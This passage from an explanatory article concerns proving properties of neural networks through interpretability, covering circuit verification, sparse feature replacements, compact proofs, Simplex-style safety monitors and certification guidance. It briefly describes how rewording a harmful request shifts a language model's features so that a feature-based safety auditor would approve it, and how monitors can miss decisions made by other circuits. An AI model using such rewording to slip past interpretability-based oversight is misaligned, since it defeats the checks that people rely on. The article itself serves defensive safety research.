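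A circuit may also match only because of the values researchers gave the components outside it. Hadad and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that required the match to hold for every combination of values those components can take over a whole region of inputs. Of the taxiway circuits found by setting the outside components to zero, 57.1% passed, compared with 63.3% of those found by setting them to average values. The verified search again produced only circuits that passed, and they were about the same size.

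This is an advance over sampling, but the proofs establish only local robustness, so they don't cover a new stretch of taxiway. They identify which filters matter but not what those filters compute. An engineer would still have to work that out for about seven filters, which is a manageable number.

### Stand-ins for the layers of a language model

In language models, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of important units explains little. Researchers therefore train a sparse replacement network to reproduce one layer's activations. This network has far more units than the layer, but only a few are active at a time, and researchers give each one a readable label. People then treat the active units, called features, and their labels as an account of what the model is computing.

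Ladner and Althoff show that an account based on features can be fragile. In one example, replacing a word in a request with a synonym changed the leading features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would have blocked the original request and approved the reworded one.

They measured this fragility by comparing the 20 strongest features before and after a change, dividing the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. For one replacement network for GPT-2, the overlap in the worst layer was 0.27 after one word was replaced with a synonym and 0.05 after a full paraphrase. Other models and replacement networks had more overlap, but all of them lost much of it under paraphrase.

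A replacement network that always activated the same harmless features would score a perfect 1 for stability but reveal nothing about the model, so Ladner and Althoff also bounded the largest difference between any number in the layer and its reproduction. For each layer, they built a set enclosing the activations that their reworded sentences produced. The verifier calculated an upper bound on the difference over this set, and a search for bad inputs gave a lower bound. The true worst case lies between the two.

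In GPT-2, the differences grew in later layers, where the researchers think they became too large to allow a meaningful interpretation. The verifier's looseness does not explain this growth, because the search also found larger differences in those layers.

They then retrained a replacement network for layer 6, penalising the difference the verifier calculated. The proved bound fell by about 90%. The average number of active features fell by 81% to 13.9, which makes the features easier to read. But only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features provably stayed in place when the wording changed.

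GPT-2 itself seems partly responsible for the instability. Its predicted next word changed for 21% of the one-word substitutions, and a faithful stand-in for an unstable model should be unstable too. If so, more faithful interpretations would make the model's faults easier to see without fixing them.

A proof for the whole model would have to show, for every layer, that everything the layer can output lies inside the set assumed for the next. Ladner and Althoff have not shown this, and at layer 6 their set is about five times too small. It is also unclear how small the difference would have to be. The braking rule has a margin of 3 metres, but nobody has calculated a comparable margin for a layer of a language model.

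### Proofs built from the mechanism

A proof can also use an explanation without replacing the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

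The network gives each number an attention weight about 3.4 times that of the number one below it, and copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. If the two largest inputs are 40 and 41, for example, 41 gets about three quarters of the attention, so the network outputs 41.

The aim was to prove a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. The most direct proof runs the network on every input. A shorter proof uses the fact that, with this architecture, the network must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs treat parts of the network separately and assume that whatever the explanation leaves out always causes the largest possible error.

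| Proof | Calculations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat parts of the network separately | 2.1 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the parts | 2.1 million | 34.9% |

These percentages all hold for the real networks, because every gap in the explanation lowers the proved accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing the proof and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks that the explanation fitted better. The proved accuracy is therefore also a test of the explanation, and a more reliable one than a few convincing diagrams.

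The main obstacle was small errors with no visible pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 terms, each between −0.1 and 0.1. If they are random and independent, their sum is typically about 0.6 in size, but a proof that uses only the range of each term has to allow for 10. The attention weights come from several tables of numbers multiplied together. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proved accuracy became useless.

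They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem could be much worse in a driving network with many layers. Replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of the typical error might help, but it would weaken the guarantee. High average accuracy is also not enough for driving, since a planner could be right on 95.3% of inputs and still fail every time a vehicle has stopped ahead.

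### Why high fidelity can mislead

Where nobody can bound the difference everywhere, engineers can measure it on samples. The usual measure is fidelity, and a tree that copies 99% of a network's decisions sounds almost perfect. But if disagreements are independent, the chance of 100 decisions in a row without one is only

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

At ten decisions per second, ten seconds of driving involves 100 decisions. The tree would need a fidelity of about 99.99% to have a 99% chance of making all of them without a disagreement.

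Real disagreements tend to cluster, as a detector's misses do, so this estimate can be too pessimistic. Fidelity also weights every decision equally, so a rule that never brakes would have 99% fidelity to a planner that brakes in 1% of its decisions.

A better approach is to test whole approaches to a vehicle and record how much later the network brakes than the rule. By the $3/n$ bound from the section on testing, 3,000 random approaches without a delay above 2.5 metres show with 95% confidence that such delays occur in fewer than one approach in 1,000. If the network also brakes as hard as the rule, the proof excludes a crash within that margin, so the crash rate has the same limit:

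$$P(\text{crash}) \;\le\; P(\text{delay above 2.5 m}) + 0$$

Engineers could get this limit by counting crashes in the same 3,000 tests, so the extracted rule adds little for a single car. It is more useful when something changes. For example, if the next car model has weaker brakes, engineers can recalculate the permitted delay and compare it with the delays they have already recorded, as long as the network's behaviour before braking stays the same. The recorded delays also show how close the car came to the limit.

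### A monitor and a fallback controller

Engineers can avoid comparing the network with a model by adding a monitor. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the standard design, called Simplex. A high-performance controller without a safety guarantee normally runs the system, and a monitor switches between it and a simple, safe controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller doesn't need to do everything the other can. In a car, for example, it might only be able to stop.

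The braking rule can serve as such a monitor. Suppose it checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and the network could accelerate the car by up to 3 metres per second squared between checks. A car travelling at 20 metres per second at one check may be 2 metres closer by the next and travelling at 20.3 metres per second, at which speed it needs 27.8 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to take over at about 29.8 metres, so the 30-metre threshold leaves a margin of only about 0.2 metres.

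This proof holds however bad the network is, and it still holds after the network is retrained. Extraction can still help, because a distilled tree that drives too slowly to replace the network may make a good fallback.

However, a cautious fallback takes over too often. If engineers prove it safe for wet roads, where the brakes might manage only 4 metres per second squared, it needs more than 52 metres to stop from the same speed and would interrupt the network at that distance even in dry weather. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) address this problem for mobile robots that follow a path in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their system calculates the safe region for the current conditions and chooses among several fallback controllers. In their tests, it stayed safe when they injected faults and when the main controller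 was a network trained by imitation.

The monitor also depends on perception. If it gets its distance from the same camera network as the planner, both miss any vehicle that the network misses. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), ordinary redundancy is still vulnerable to this problem because learned components often share design faults and fail together. A monitor with a different kind of sensor, such as radar, is less likely to fail at the same time. *Synergistic Simplex* applies the same idea to perception by pairing the learned part with a safety part.

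When the black-box parts come from different suppliers, Burgio and colleagues suggest monitoring each part's assumptions and guarantees. They warn that a simple pass-or-fail check does not suit learned parts, whose outputs are uncertain. For example, a drowsiness detector might predict, with some level of confidence, that the driver will fall asleep in five minutes, and the monitor cannot check that prediction immediately.

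A working fallback can also hide how often the planner fails. In the cyclist case, the safety driver credited Motional's planner with stops that a separate emergency system had made. Engineers should therefore record every takeover as a planner fault.

### When several explanations fit one network

A network can have more than one valid explanation, although we have so far assumed that there is a single right one to extract. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations are unique on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

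The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two units to five. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer, but multiple explanations remained.

A toy example from Hadad and colleagues shows how this can happen. A network combines the outputs of six components by XOR, and the result always equals the input $x_2$. One component outputs $x_2$ directly. Two others output $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ stands for XOR, and together they give the same answer:

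$$x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$$

Either the single component or the pair is a complete circuit, and they have no part in common.

Larger networks show signs of the same thing. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied language models that correctly answered "Scar" to a two-step question about *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of 12 chosen neurons from a simpler question about the main character changed the answer to "Simba". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for this and similar questions in three models. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

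The choice of method can also change the explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the circuit behind one language task in GPT-2, using thousands of combinations of published settings. A fixed program turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU AI Act. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. Standardising the most influential setting lowered the rate only to 59.4%. The study covers one small model and one task, but both are among the most thoroughly studied in the field.

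Mahale tested whether the circuits look different but do the same job, and found almost no functional agreement between them, so that possibility does not explain those results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) does report it for Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't leave a single circuit either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that many incompatible circuits remain after researchers select for both accuracy and small size. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that some non-uniqueness is necessary for comparing interpretations at all.

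This matters less for a proof about behaviour, because if two circuits both provably stay within the tolerance, engineers can base the proof on either one. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar pragmatic view that an explanation only has to be good enough for prediction and control.

An explanation of a network can be wrong outside the region where engineers proved that the two match. Suppose engineers have studied a network only at 20 metres per second, where it brakes 30 metres from a stopped vehicle. The network may be braking whenever the vehicle is 30 metres away or whenever it is 1.5 seconds away, and at that speed the two rules are identical. At 21.5 metres per second, the car needs 31 metres to stop. The time rule brakes at 32 metres and avoids a crash, but the distance rule still brakes at 30 metres and causes one.

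Monitoring and repair are also risky when several circuits can produce the same output. A monitor that reads one circuit may miss a dangerous decision that comes from another, and editing one circuit may not fix the fault.

### What certification guidance accepts

Aviation regulators rely mainly on requirements, testing, controls on data and monitoring, and do not expect engineers to recover a network's full algorithm. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operating conditions, including tests of unusual situations and records of how developers selected and labelled the data. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that EASA will at first exclude machine learning from the two most critical assurance levels, and that it expects extra safety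 measures where full insight into a model is impossible. The paper lists formal methods and run-time monitors among the forms of evidence still being explored. A joint project by EASA and Collins Aerospace studied a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings, and found that formal methods can support some objectives on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The American regulator, the FAA, works case by case. It has agreed with Collins on the evidence for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, who makes the decision.

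Much of the relevant guidance is still provisional. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, and its draft guidance of June 2026 extends to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the planned industry standard for machine learning in aircraft as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. For cars, Burgio and colleagues treat compliance with ISO 26262, the general safety standard for vehicle electronics, as essential. ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, adds guidance on data, testing and the evidence needed for an overall safety argument. A proof about an extracted model could be part of that argument, together with evidence that the model matches what the car runs.
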